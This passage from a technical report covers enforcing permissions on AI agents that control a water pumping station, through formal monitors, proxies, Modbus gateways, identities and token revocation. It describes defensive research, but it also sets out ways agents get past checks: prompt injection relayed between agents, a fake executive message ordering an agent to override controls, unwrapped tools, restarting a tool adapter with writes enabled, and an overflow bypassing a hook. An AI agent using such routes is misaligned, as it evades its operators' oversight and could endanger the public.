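and then adds |s′ − s| to M. A short proof by induction covers any number of calls. M starts at zero. An allowed call leaves it at 100 or less, because that was the condition for allowing the call, and a refused call doesn't change it. M therefore never exceeds 100, and the agent can make at most twenty five-point changes in a shift.

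Cedar could apply this rule if the enforcement point supplied M as a fact. But the Cedar policy doesn't describe how M changes between calls, so a solver that analyses only the policy can't prove that the limit holds for a whole shift. Three research systems from 2026 enforce policies that include this kind of memory.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which each permission can have a quota. The core of the system's monitor is written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. This core deducts from the quota before the tool runs and does not restore the amount if the tool fails. It also records earlier calls, the addresses the agent has looked up, and the source and sensitivity of each value the agent uses.

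Quotas make edits harder to judge, because widening a permission can block legitimate work. Suppose the maintenance agent's first permission lets it file one work order for the pump, and its second lets it file one for the gauge. An engineer then widens the first to cover either device. If the agent files the gauge order first, the monitor counts it against the first permission that matches, which is the widened one. The agent then can't file the pump order, but it could file a second gauge order, which nobody intended.

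Agenra's checker certifies an edit to a policy if it can prove that every sequence of calls that worked before the edit still works afterwards. On 51 edits that the researchers wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising an email quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but permits a second email. If the checker can't certify an edit, engineers can search the possible sequences of calls for a forbidden one. For a task with six tools, the search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight, so it suits only short tasks.

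Agenra could limit the operations agent to twenty speed changes in a task. It counts uses rather than adding up amounts, so its quotas don't directly express a limit on total movement. The quotas also have no timed reset, so they don't directly express a limit of two calls in any 60 seconds.

**Labels that follow data.** *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) monitors coding agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds any network requests. It infers what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks those actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and tries to upload it again. Tether allows the first upload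 and blocks the second because the inventory's "sensitive" label moved to the report with the data.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove that seven properties of their 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's working context. Their method depends on being able to undo a command, which is possible with files but not with a pump. A monitor could hold a pump-speed command while it checked the rules, but it could not first test the command on a disposable copy of the town's water supply.

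**A graph of influences.** FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with links showing what may have influenced what. Its rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for databases. A rule for the pump might read:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e2), Tainted(e2).
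Deny(a)    :- SetsPumpSpeed(a), Tainted(a).
```

The first line marks untrusted input as tainted. The second marks anything that depends on a tainted event, and because it is recursive, it covers chains of any length. If an intruder's comment reaches the maintenance agent, which then messages the operations agent, the third line blocks the operations agent's call for 60 percent. SEAgent's rules might have needed a separate pattern for this longer path.

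| System | What it remembers | What is established | Added time | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Quotas used, earlier calls, addresses, source and sensitivity of values | Lean proofs that quotas hold and certified edits preserve old sequences | 1.3 to 3.0 ms per short workflow, against 0.8 to 1.5 ms for a version in Python | No clear loss compared with unguarded agents |
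| Tether | Sensitivity of files and of what the agent has seen; the agent's privilege | Lean proofs of seven properties of one policy | No figure, but tracing slowed the experiments | Blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%); completion not measured |
| FORGE | Graph of messages, calls, results and their influences | By design, a denied action never runs if the monitor sees every call and true facts | Under 1 ms per decision; whole tasks took under 7% longer in customer service and 35 to 104% longer in data-leak tests | Completion rose from 74.7 to 81.5% on airline tasks and fell from 83.7 to 62.5% on AgentDojo |

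FORGE probably had opposite effects on task completion because its policies differed between the tests. In the airline tests, the rules encoded the company's own procedures, and a blocked agent received an explanation it could use to correct its next attempt. On AgentDojo, the rules blocked actions that FORGE couldn't trace to something the user had asked for, including many useful ones. They reduced attack success from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. A stricter policy in the same monitor reduced it to 0.6 percent, but the agent completed only 33.2 percent of its tasks. At a pumping station, false refusals are likely to do more harm than a delay of a few milliseconds.

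The evidence for the security results is also narrower than the proofs might suggest. An unguarded Qwen model sent unauthorised emails in 15 of 20 attacked runs. Agenra stopped all of these emails, but so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, which excluded background processes and databases. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it may do less well on unfamiliar tasks. They concluded that no formal monitor could judge 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other, because judging them requires understanding the content, for example to tell whether an edit to a permitted file adds malicious code.

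### Where proof runs out

Some questions about access can't be answered by any general method. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights in the cells. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands could ever give a particular right to someone who lacked it. This is because commands that keep adding rows and columns can imitate any computer program, using the table as memory, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, no algorithm can solve the problem even in the "monotonic" case, where commands never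 take anything away.

This result doesn't rule out proofs about a particular system. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change to the table, although they considered such systems not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 proof of how hard that restricted problem is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. In *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (2006), Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi identified several questions that software can always answer about a policy in a changing environment.

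The station's policy avoids the difficulty because its three agents have fixed roles and can't grant permissions. The 1976 result would be relevant if agents could start helper agents and pass permissions to them without limit. If the number of agents and objects is capped, only finitely many tables are possible, so software could in principle check them all.

A proof also assumes that its input facts are true. Suppose the enforcement point last set the pump to 50 percent and stored that value, but an operator has since used the station's local screen to reduce the speed to 40. The agent requests 55. The enforcement point calculates a change of five points and allows it, but the pump jumps by fifteen. Reading the speed from the controller just before each decision would fix this case only if the reading is correct. Agenra has the same weakness, because an attacker who controls its address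 directory can supply a wrong address that the monitor then correctly enforces.

The proof doesn't cover calls that never reach the enforcement point. A program that opens its own raw network connection bypasses FORGE, just as commands from the AI assistant in the engineer's session bypass the tool server.

A monitor that sees every call and has the right facts may still enforce the wrong rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the guarantees of such monitors as conditional on the supplied policy being correct. During Agenra's development, for example, the researchers wanted an agent to send Alice a cleaned version of a private report. Their first policy required the text to be public and the recipient to be Alice, but it didn't require the text to come from the cleaning step. When they replayed recorded calls, the policy allowed five that would have sent her unrelated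 public text. Adding that requirement blocked all five. But an agent could still run an attacker's text through the cleaning step and send her the result, because the new rule doesn't check what went into that step. Closing this gap requires another rule. The machine-checked proofs about the monitor could have been the same for every version of the policy.

### Measuring the access that defences leave open

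A proof checks a policy against its stated requirements. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a defence's decisions with what a task needs. Counting successful attacks can miss access that the task doesn't need, because an attack also fails if the agent ignores the planted instruction, even when the defence would have allowed the harmful call.

They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, each with a known solution. At each step of the solution, Ajar asks the defence about calls the agent might make next. Some are necessary, while others use the wrong tool, the wrong file or an attacker's account number. The main score, over-privilege leakage, is the share of unnecessary calls that the defence allows, weighted by potential harm:

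leakage = (total weight of unnecessary calls allowed) ÷ (total weight of all unnecessary calls tested)

Reading or drafting something of the user's own has a weight of 1, a reversible action that affects someone else 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user 9, and an irreversible action that affects others or moves money 27. Because a defence could score zero by refusing everything, Sharma and colleagues also measured the share of necessary calls each defence allowed. The table gives the results for defences using Claude Sonnet 5, along with two reference points.

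| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant (a model predicts the user's decision on each call) | 0.081 | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL (tracks where data came from) | 0.090 | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent (updates its policy during the task) | 0.103 | 90.2% | None |
| AC4A (a model writes one policy per task) | 0.111 | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
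| Claude Code's Auto mode (a model judges each call) | 0.301 | Not measured | −3.4 points |
| Reference: right tools, any arguments | 0.355 | 100% | Not applicable |
| Reference: exact arguments from the known solutions | 0.002 | 91% | Not applicable |

Low leakage doesn't seem to trade off simply against useful work. Progent and AC4A leaked almost the same amount, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo to 1 percent in its designers' most permissive test, but Ajar found that Progent would have allowed the harmful calls in 34 of 609 attacks. Limiting arguments clearly matters, since the list that permitted tools without limiting their arguments had the highest leakage in the table.

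The ranking of the first four defences is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27 percent of the labels that mark a call as necessary or unnecessary, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules for generating calls.

Engineers would also need to rethink the weights for a plant. Suppose the operations agent's task needs only a speed of 55 percent, and Ajar tests four unnecessary calls. The station's policy allows the agent to read the flow (weight 1) and set the speed to 60 percent (weight 3, if a speed change counts as reversible). It blocks the agent from filing a work order (3) or writing to the safety controller (27). Leakage is 4 ÷ 34, or about 0.12. But if engineers treat the speed change as irreversible because it could flood a street, its weight rises to 27 and the same policy's leakage rises to 28 ÷ 58, or about 0.48.

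## Where in the network must the check be made?

If a command reaches the pump's controller by a route that bypasses the enforcement point, neither a proof about the policy nor Ajar's leakage score covers it. Every call that can change the process must therefore pass through the enforcement point, and the agent must not be able to alter that point.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) supports the second condition with an old argument from network design that a job should be left to the machines at the ends of a connection if only they can do it correctly and completely. An agent can't enforce its own limits correctly and completely, because anyone who manipulates the agent also manipulates the limits.

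### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside it

The easiest check to add is an instruction to the model. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested such instructions on 200 tasks designed to induce a model to use a forbidden office tool. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer messaged a data-analysis agent, telling it to override the access controls and pay a refund. Each model could see between 71 and 182 tools, some permitted and some forbidden.

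Without guidance, the three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest, the rate was 4.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Uppala also tested a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and the tools. The proxy removed forbidden tools from the tool list and checked each call again before passing it on, and the rate fell to zero for all three models.

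The zero was certain in advance because the models could choose only from the tools on the list. The other rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the models had to call a tool every time. When the models could decline and no permitted tool could satisfy the request, Haiku with the prompt made no call in 99 percent of cases, but Llama made none in only 13 percent. Stronger models may comply more often, but a plant that relied on the prompt would have to retest whenever it changed the model, while the proxy's rule works the same way for any model. However, the proxy checks only which tool the agent calls, so it would let the operations agent ask for 75 percent.

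In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a boundary that checks each call before the tool runs and removes protected records and fields from the response before the model reads it. They ran 3,621 trials with four models and imitations of two office products, Jira and ServiceNow. The table compares agents with no data-handling rules, agents with six rules in the prompt, and agents with the same rules plus the boundary.

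| Share of trials (percent) | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Final answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Task judged fulfilled | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |

With the rules in the prompt, the agents revealed less in their final answers, but the rules had little effect on what they read or changed. For a pump, the forbidden changes matter most, because pumping can't be undone. Having another model review each answer didn't solve the problem either, because the review came after the tools had run. In a comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents with a reviewer still exposed data or made a forbidden change in 58.6 percent of trials.

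The boundary also prevented useful work. Fulfilment fell partly because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy refused or held for approval. But agents also fulfilled only 71.7 percent of the 54 tasks that should have gone through with some trimming.

The data's owner sets the limit on what any agent may do, and Millstone and colleagues proved that the rules for one agent can only narrow that limit. For the proof to hold in a plant, the caller's identity must come from outside the model, as it does at the station, and the component that translates calls must expose every field the policy restricts. In their design the boundary holds the credential for the tool, so an agent that finds another route has no credential to present. They did not evaluate their production controls on writes, and no trial involved physical equipment. Even for office software, *Authorization Architectures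 for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviewed 89 sources, lists enforcement at the moment of the call among the main unresolved gaps.

### Four places for the check

A plant can check calls on the computer that runs the agent, in a tool gateway in the buffer network, in a gateway that reads the industrial protocol at the edge of the control zone, or on the controller. The delays below come from different machines and tests, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

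| Place | What the check can read | What can avoid it | Delay in tests | Works when the station is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's host | The whole tool call, and often the task and the person behind it | Tools that bypass the check; a stolen token used from another computer | 0.5 to 44 ms | Yes, with a decision point at the station |
| Tool gateway in the buffer network | Tool, arguments, agent's identity | Anything already on the plant's side of the buffer | 92 ms, plus the radio | No |
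| Protocol-aware gateway at the zone boundary | Function code, register, value, sending machine | Devices inside the control zone | 2.6 to 24.7 ms through a read-only gateway | Yes |
| Controller | Every command that arrives, and the state of the process | Anyone who can reprogram it | No comparable figure | Yes |

Most of the figures for the agent's host and the tool gateway come from Shaw's *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026). Shaw built a system in which checks at several places consult the same decision point, then sent the same test calls through each. The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds for checks in a wrapper in the agent's own code, 43.9 for those in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call, and 91.8 for those in a gateway in front of the tool server. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports 0.47 milliseconds per call for a simpler proxy on the agent's side. These delays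 are all negligible for the pump.

Each check's decision matched the wrapper's on every test call it could carry, with one exception. The hook failed before consulting the decision point if a call contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more. Under a strict setting, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. Under the default setting, it did not stop the call, so an agent at the station could have bypassed the policy by requesting a speed of ten quadrillion percent. The tool server's range check would still have refused that request, which is a good reason to have more than one check.

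Checks on the host are also the easiest to avoid. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that an agent can bypass the wrapper through a single unwrapped tool. The operating system can close much of this gap by blocking the agent's network connections unless they go through the check, although files and shared memory need separate restrictions. An agent may even be able to change a setting on a tool server. The adapter reads Xavier and colleagues' write switch from its environment, so an agent that could run commands on the same computer might restart the adapter with writing enabled. The station's tool server should therefore run under an account that the agents can't control, or on a separate computer.

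A tool gateway is harder to bypass if the tool servers refuse all other connections. *Mandato* (2026) describes a design in which the gateway appears to the agent as the tool server, and the real servers accept only connections that use the gateway's own certificate. The buffer network is a sensible place for the gateway when agents on the business side need to reach the plant, but a poor one for the station's agents, whose calls would have to travel by radio to the buffer network and back to reach a pump at the same site.

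The controller is the last place where software can reject a command. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a relay program that runs on the same machine as OpenPLC, an open-source controller. The relay takes over the usual Modbus port, moves OpenPLC to another port and blocks outside access to that new port, so even a device inside the control zone has to go through the relay. Few plants could copy this on existing equipment. According to CISA's April 2026 guide, makers often tie a device's application and operating system so closely that owners can't add software, and warranties may forbid it. Engineers can usually still add a rule to the controller's own program.

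### Why permission to use Modbus is too broad

An ordinary firewall rule names the sending machine, the receiving machine and a port number. Modbus usually uses port 502, so the station's rule might let the tool server reach the controller on that port. Everything that distinguishes one Modbus request from another comes later in the message. The function code gives the operation, such as 3 to read registers or 6 to write one, and is followed by the register's address and, for a write, the new value.

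Suppose register 10 holds the pump's speed, and register 11 holds the tank level, in percent, at which the controller stops the pump.

| Request | Function code | Register | Value | Rule on machines and port | Rule that also permits codes 3 and 6 | Rule that also limits registers and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the speed | 3 | 10 | None | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Set the speed to 55 percent | 6 | 10 | 55 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
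| Set the speed to 100 percent | 6 | 10 | 100 | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Stop the pump only at a level of 120 percent | 6 | 11 | 120 | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The last request is the worst because the tank would overflow before the pump stopped. Only a gateway that reads the function code, register and value can distinguish it from a harmless change of speed. The gateway must also check every register in a code 16 request, which writes several neighbouring registers at once. For example, if a request writes the values 55 and 120 starting at register 10, the first value makes a permitted change, but the second disables the full-tank rule.

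Medam and Quinelato give a procedure for deriving such rules from a plant's risk assessment. For each security goal, the analyst identifies what needs protection, whose request could reach it, and whether a decision in the network could enforce the goal. Goals about who may reach a device lead to identity rules, while goals about what an admitted user may do lead to a further rule on the industrial command. If a device can't check credentials, the conduit in front of it enforces the rule instead.

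In one example, a car factory lets suppliers connect to old controllers through a Modbus proxy. The proxy permits function codes 3 and 4, which read registers, and denies the write codes 5, 6, 15 and 16 and any unknown code. It answers a denied request with a Modbus error, so the request fails at once and the sender isn't left waiting. If the proxy can't parse a message, it closes the connection.

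These rules would suit the observer and maintenance agents, which never write to the controller. The operations agent needs an exception for code 6, register 10 and values from 40 to 60, but Medam and Quinelato's rules don't limit registers or values. They worked out the rules on paper and reported no tests. Their proxy also identifies a connection rather than a user, so staff must match its log against another system's to learn who sent a command.

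A gateway must also be able to interpret the protocol in use. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to help develop tools against Siemens S7 controllers exposed to the internet. According to Medam and Quinelato, that activity used the S7comm protocol, which a Modbus proxy can't interpret.

### Putting a gateway in front of old equipment

A protocol-aware filter leaves the old protocol in use on both sides. A gateway can instead communicate with the old device in its own protocol and offer the data to all other systems through a secure one. In *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0*, Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues (2026) built such a gateway, SigmaServer, which presents old devices as OPC UA servers.

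Earlier products often merge many devices into one large OPC UA server. The devices' names can then clash, and industrial software that expects fixed names may stop working. SigmaServer instead creates a separate server for each device, with its own port. One part of the program polls the old devices and puts their readings in a shared store, and another uses that store to answer requests over encrypted, authenticated connections, so no message passes directly between a device and whoever requests its data.

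The gateway's internal processing took 21 microseconds on average. In 14,287 measurements of the whole path, a value took between 2.6 and 24.7 milliseconds to arrive. Polling adds much more delay. If the gateway and its client each poll once a second and each transfer takes 5 milliseconds, a reading can be 2.01 seconds old in the worst case, compared with 1.005 seconds without the gateway. That delay is acceptable for a slowly filling tank, but a rule that depends on the pump's current speed should use a direct reading from the pump.

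SigmaServer only reads from old devices so far. It suits the observer agent because the gateway has no function for writing to the controller, but the operations agent would need something else.

The encryption and login do not protect the old side of the gateway. Sain and colleagues describe an attack in which someone plugs a small computer into the old network and alters the temperature readings on their way to SigmaServer. The gateway then delivers false readings over a secure connection, and operators see a normal temperature while the machine overheats. *Prezta* (2026) adds that a flaw in a gateway can expose every device behind it. CISA and its co-authors advise plants to patch remote access systems and devices at the network's edge more often than other equipment, partly because these systems and devices often serve as enforcement points.

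### Separate identities for IT and OT

An enforcement point must also identify the agent that is calling. CISA and its co-authors advise against connecting IT and OT identity systems directly, so the company's user directory is a poor source for this. Intruders have stolen credentials from Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of accounts, and those credentials may also work in the plant if it shares the directory. If a plant needs Active Directory, the guide recommends a separate installation with no trust between it and the company's.

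Remote users should connect through a jump host, a hardened computer in the plant's buffer network that serves as the only entrance. It requires more than one proof of identity, and the guide also suggests recording sessions. Where a device can't check identity, the plant should add compensating controls around it, such as broad roles, network segmentation, separate monitoring or physical barriers.

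Jump hosts suit people better than agents. If an engineer lets an AI assistant control the session, the recording may not show which of them chose a command. The guide's advice on identity doesn't mention AI agents, but a plant could apply it to give the operations agent its own identity.

1. The IT department registers the agent as `agent-114`. This identity works only in business systems.
2. An OT administrator enters through the jump host and creates a new identity, `station1-ops`, in the plant's own directory, with the operations role. The record mentions `agent-114` for reference only.
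3. The station's computer generates a secret key and keeps it outside the model's reach. The plant's own certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the key to `station1-ops`.
4. The station's tool server accepts only certificates from the plant's authority. It refuses a token for `agent-114`, even a valid one that claims the operations role.
5. A request that starts on the business network crosses the buffer as data, such as a work order with the requester's name. The plant looks up that person in its own records before any agent acts on the request.

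A valid certificate might carry a role that the station's policy doesn't define, perhaps because someone renamed the role. Medam and Quinelato would isolate the connection and raise an alarm. They found no equivalent rule in the standards they checked.

The main drawback of separate identities is that `station1-ops` keeps working when the IT department disables `agent-114`. The plant could accept notices from IT that suspend an agent but never grant access. An intruder on the business network could then stop the agent, but couldn't use the notices to control the pump.

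### The pumping station's checks

The station should have checks at three places, all on its own side of the radio link. The tool server uses a decision point at the station to check the agent's role, the person, the task, the arguments and the number of recent calls. A protocol-aware gateway on separate hardware guards the conduit to the control zone. It lets the tool server read the three measurements and write whole numbers from 40 to 60 to register 10, at most twice in any 60 seconds.

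The controller's program applies the agent's speed range again and stops the pump when the tank is nearly full. Operators sometimes need speeds outside that range, so they should have their own register. The program should ignore register 10 whenever an operator takes over. The gateway needs a separate rule for the operators' system at the control centre, with an encrypted tunnel to authenticate the sending machine.

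| Event | Tool server | Protocol-aware gateway | Controller's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent asks for 55 percent | Refuses | Not reached | Not reached |
| Operations agent asks for 75 percent through a leftover `write_register` tool | May allow | Refuses | Not reached |
| Intruder on the agents' computer sends 60 percent straight to the controller | Bypassed | Allows | Stops the pump when the tank is nearly full |
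| Assistant in the engineer's session sends a new controller program from the control centre | Bypassed | Refuses, unless staff have opened the route for maintenance | Replaced if the route is open |
| Someone plugs a laptop into the control zone and writes to register 11 | Bypassed | Bypassed | Accepts, unless the program fixes the full-tank level |

Both the gateway and the tool server need to check requests. The gateway can't distinguish the three agents, because their requests all come from the same machine, and an intruder on that machine may be able to bypass the tool server. Several checks also need more maintenance. If engineers raise the upper limit to 65 percent in the tool server but forget to change it in the gateway, the agent's calls for 61 to 65 percent will fail.

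The safety system has to stay independent of all these checks, because several of them can fail for the same reason. An engineer might type 100 instead of 60 in all three places, or one faulty gauge might give both the agent and the controller a wrong reading. The same problem appeared in tests of Shaw's system, which evaluates every request with two policy engines and returns no decision if their answers differ. The engines share some code, and when Shaw planted faults in it, five of them changed both answers in the same way, so comparing the answers did not reveal those faults.

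The safety system at the station therefore needs its own pressure sensor, logic and means of cutting power to the pump. It must be able to stop the pump without authorization from a decision point, and it should work even if the tool server, the gateway and the controller have all failed. CISA and its co-authors likewise recommend separating safety systems from control systems, so that an attacker who takes over the controls can't also disable the protection. The one-way link out of the safety zone provides that separation. A person should have to press a button at the station to restart the pump after a safety stop.

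## How quickly can a permission be withdrawn while the site is connected?

An enforcement point keeps applying the permissions it holds until a change reaches it. If the control centre decides at 14:00 that the operations agent should stop setting the pump's speed, the station's tool server might reject the agent's next call or keep accepting calls for months, depending on how the decision reaches it. Even with a working radio link, much of the delay can come earlier, before anyone notices that something is wrong.

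### What should trigger a withdrawal

| Trigger | Example at the station | Who or what can notice it | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | The morning peak has passed | Tool server, from the task's end time | End write access |
| The role has changed | An administrator makes the operations agent an observer | Control centre | End write access, keep read access |
| The plant's state has changed | The tank's level gauge fails | Controller | Suspend write access until the repair |
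| The agent behaves abnormally | It keeps switching between 40 and 60 percent | A monitor outside the agent | Narrow the range and alert an operator |
| An integrity check fails | The agent's model file differs from the approved one | Station's computer | End all access |
| An operator orders it | Someone at the control centre presses "stop agent" | The operator | End write access at once |

Refresh tokens may be the easiest of these to forget. OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a submission from a standards body for digital identity, warns that an agent may still hold active refresh tokens after its task is complete. A refresh token lets software obtain new access tokens, so the agent could keep renewing access that nobody needs. The foundation also wants organisations to be able to cut off one agent without affecting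 its owner's account or other agents. The station can do this because each agent has its own identity.

An operator's order needs no confirmation, but automatic triggers make mistakes. At two calls a minute, the operations agent can make 2,880 calls a day. If a monitor wrongly flags one call in a thousand, it will raise nearly three false alarms a day. If the agent misbehaves once a month and the monitor always catches it, staff will see about 86 false alarms for every true one.

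The harm from a false alarm depends on what controls the pump afterwards. If an ordinary control program takes over, the pump may run only slightly less efficiently, but if the pump stays at its last speed while demand rises, pressure falls. Frequent false alarms also tempt staff to switch the monitor off.

One remedy is to match the response to the evidence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests that a deployment might only record an isolated, minor anomaly, act on other anomalies only after they recur or a second source supports them, and intervene at once on credible evidence of serious misbehaviour. In the example above, requiring the monitor to flag two calls in a row would reduce false alarms to about one a year if its errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a stuck gauge could make every call look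 wrong.

Shajari also suggests narrowing an agent's authority faster than restoring it, with a cool-down period so that access doesn't repeatedly switch on and off. This seems right for a pump, where a monitor could narrow the range to 45 to 55 percent by itself but only a person could widen it. Shajari didn't test any detector of abnormal behaviour, so a plant would have to find its own thresholds.

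### How the tool server learns of the decision

The simplest method is to give each token an expiry time, after which the tool server refuses it without needing a withdrawal message. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent work expire within minutes, but its members have seen production systems with tokens that last four months, enough time for the operations agent to make about 345,000 calls.

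To end a token before it expires, someone has to tell the authorization server that issued it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, a 2013 internet standard from the IETF, defines a request for this. The client sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it and, where applicable, other tokens based on the same grant. This is useful when an agent has finished its task, but less useful when the agent has been hijacked, because the client that sends the request is part of the software under suspicion. In that case, an administrator would have to invalidate the token at the authorization server.

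The tool server may still accept the token after the permission is withdrawn. Many tokens are self-contained, so a server can verify the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. A late draft of the standard by Lodderstedt describes invalidation as immediate but adds that, in practice, news of it may have reached some servers and not others.

The tool server can close this gap by checking with the issuer at every call that the token is still valid, a method called introspection. The OpenID Foundation recommends either introspection or an active revocation list, so that an organisation can stop a token as soon as it detects a violation. Introspection would add considerable overhead for an agent that makes thousands of calls a second. The operations agent would need at most two short exchanges a minute over the radio, which is a small load, but every call would then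 depend on the radio link.

The issuer can also report a withdrawal without waiting for a query. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2024) describes how one system passes security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events for "human or robotic users", devices and sessions. Both specifications became final in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

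1. An operator orders the withdrawal. The control centre's authorization server creates a signed message that names the operations agent's session, gives the event type "session revoked" and states when the revocation happened.
2. The server sends the message over the radio to the station's decision point. Alternatively, the decision point asks for new messages at regular intervals, which suits a firewall that blocks incoming connections but adds the interval to the delay.
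3. The decision point checks the signature and marks the session as ended.
4. The agent asks for 55 percent, and the tool server refuses.

Among the other event types, "token claims change" can report a new role, and "device compliance change" can report that the station's computer has failed an integrity check. "Risk level change" gives a level of low, medium or high, which would support the graded response to abnormal behaviour. No event type describes the state of a physical process, so the station itself should check for a failed gauge.

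A plant should also check which events its products support. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these events. Its July version covers session revocation, credential changes and device compliance, but not role or risk changes. Two products could therefore meet the profile and still be unable to exchange an alert that an agent's risk level has risen.

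The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages between cooperating systems, but the receiver still has to act on them. The server also may not send a message immediately. In one of the specification's examples, it issues the message 168 seconds after the revocation being reported. The times are only illustrative, but a delay that long would allow the operations agent six more calls.

### Choosing the length of a lease

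A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. During the lease, a computer can use its copy without checking whether the file has changed, because the server won't change the file without the computer's approval. If the computer has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

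A lease on a permission offers similar certainty. The control centre can decide at any time not to renew it. The centre can't be sure the agent has lost access until the current lease ends, but after that it needs no confirmation from the station.

Short leases limit the wait, while long ones save messages. In Gray and Cheriton's model, when nobody else is changing the same file, a lease reduces the checking traffic to this fraction of what a check at every use would need:

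1 ÷ (1 + R × t)

Here R is the number of uses per second and t is the usable length of the lease in seconds. The recorded rate was 0.864 uses per second, so a lease of 10 seconds reduces the traffic to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.864 × 10), or about 10 percent, and longer leases saved little more.

The operations agent uses its permission at most once every 30 seconds on average, so it would need a lease of a little over four minutes for the same saving. The radio can easily carry the extra messages, so reducing traffic is a poor reason to give this agent a long lease. A better reason is that the station may need to keep working after the radio fails.

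Clocks need some care as well. Gray and Cheriton shorten the usable lease by the time the message takes to arrive and by an allowance for differences between clocks:

usable length = lease length − delivery time − clock allowance

Suppose the control centre grants 30 minutes, the message takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the two clocks may disagree by 10 seconds. The tool server should then stop accepting calls after 29 minutes and 48 seconds. Without this 12-second allowance, the control centre might assume that the agent had stopped while the tool server was still accepting its calls.

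### How many calls still get through

The length of a delay matters because the agent can keep acting in the meantime. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, calculated the largest number of calls an agent can make after the authority starts to revoke its permission. The paper compares a permission held away from its issuer to a local copy of data, which may be out of date.

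The calculation covers pushed events, periodic checks, leases and operation budgets. An operation budget is a permission that ends after a set number of calls unless the holder renews it. In the table, v is the agent's rate of calls, d the network delay, c the time between checks, T the length of the lease and n the budget. The last column gives the values for the operations agent, with a delay of 5 seconds, a check every minute, a 30-minute lease or a budget of 10 calls.

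| Method | Most calls after revocation | Calls by Parakhin's simulated agent | Most calls by the operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed event | v × d | 500 | 2 |
| Periodic check | v × (d + c) | 2,400 | 4 |
| Lease | v × T | 6,000 | 60 |
| Operation budget | n | 50 | 10 |

(For the operations agent, v × d comes to only a sixth of a call. But the limit of two calls in any 60 seconds lets the agent make both within the 5-second delay, so the true maximum is 2. The periodic check rises from about 2 to 4 for the same reason.)

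The simulated agent copied sales records at 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The authority revoked its permission at the start. A pushed event took 5 ticks to arrive, a lease lasted 60 ticks, and a budget covered 50 calls. Parakhin calls the fourth method checking on use, but the agent in this test checked its permission only every 23 ticks, so the test's figure of 2,400 calls overstates how many would get through if the agent checked at every call.

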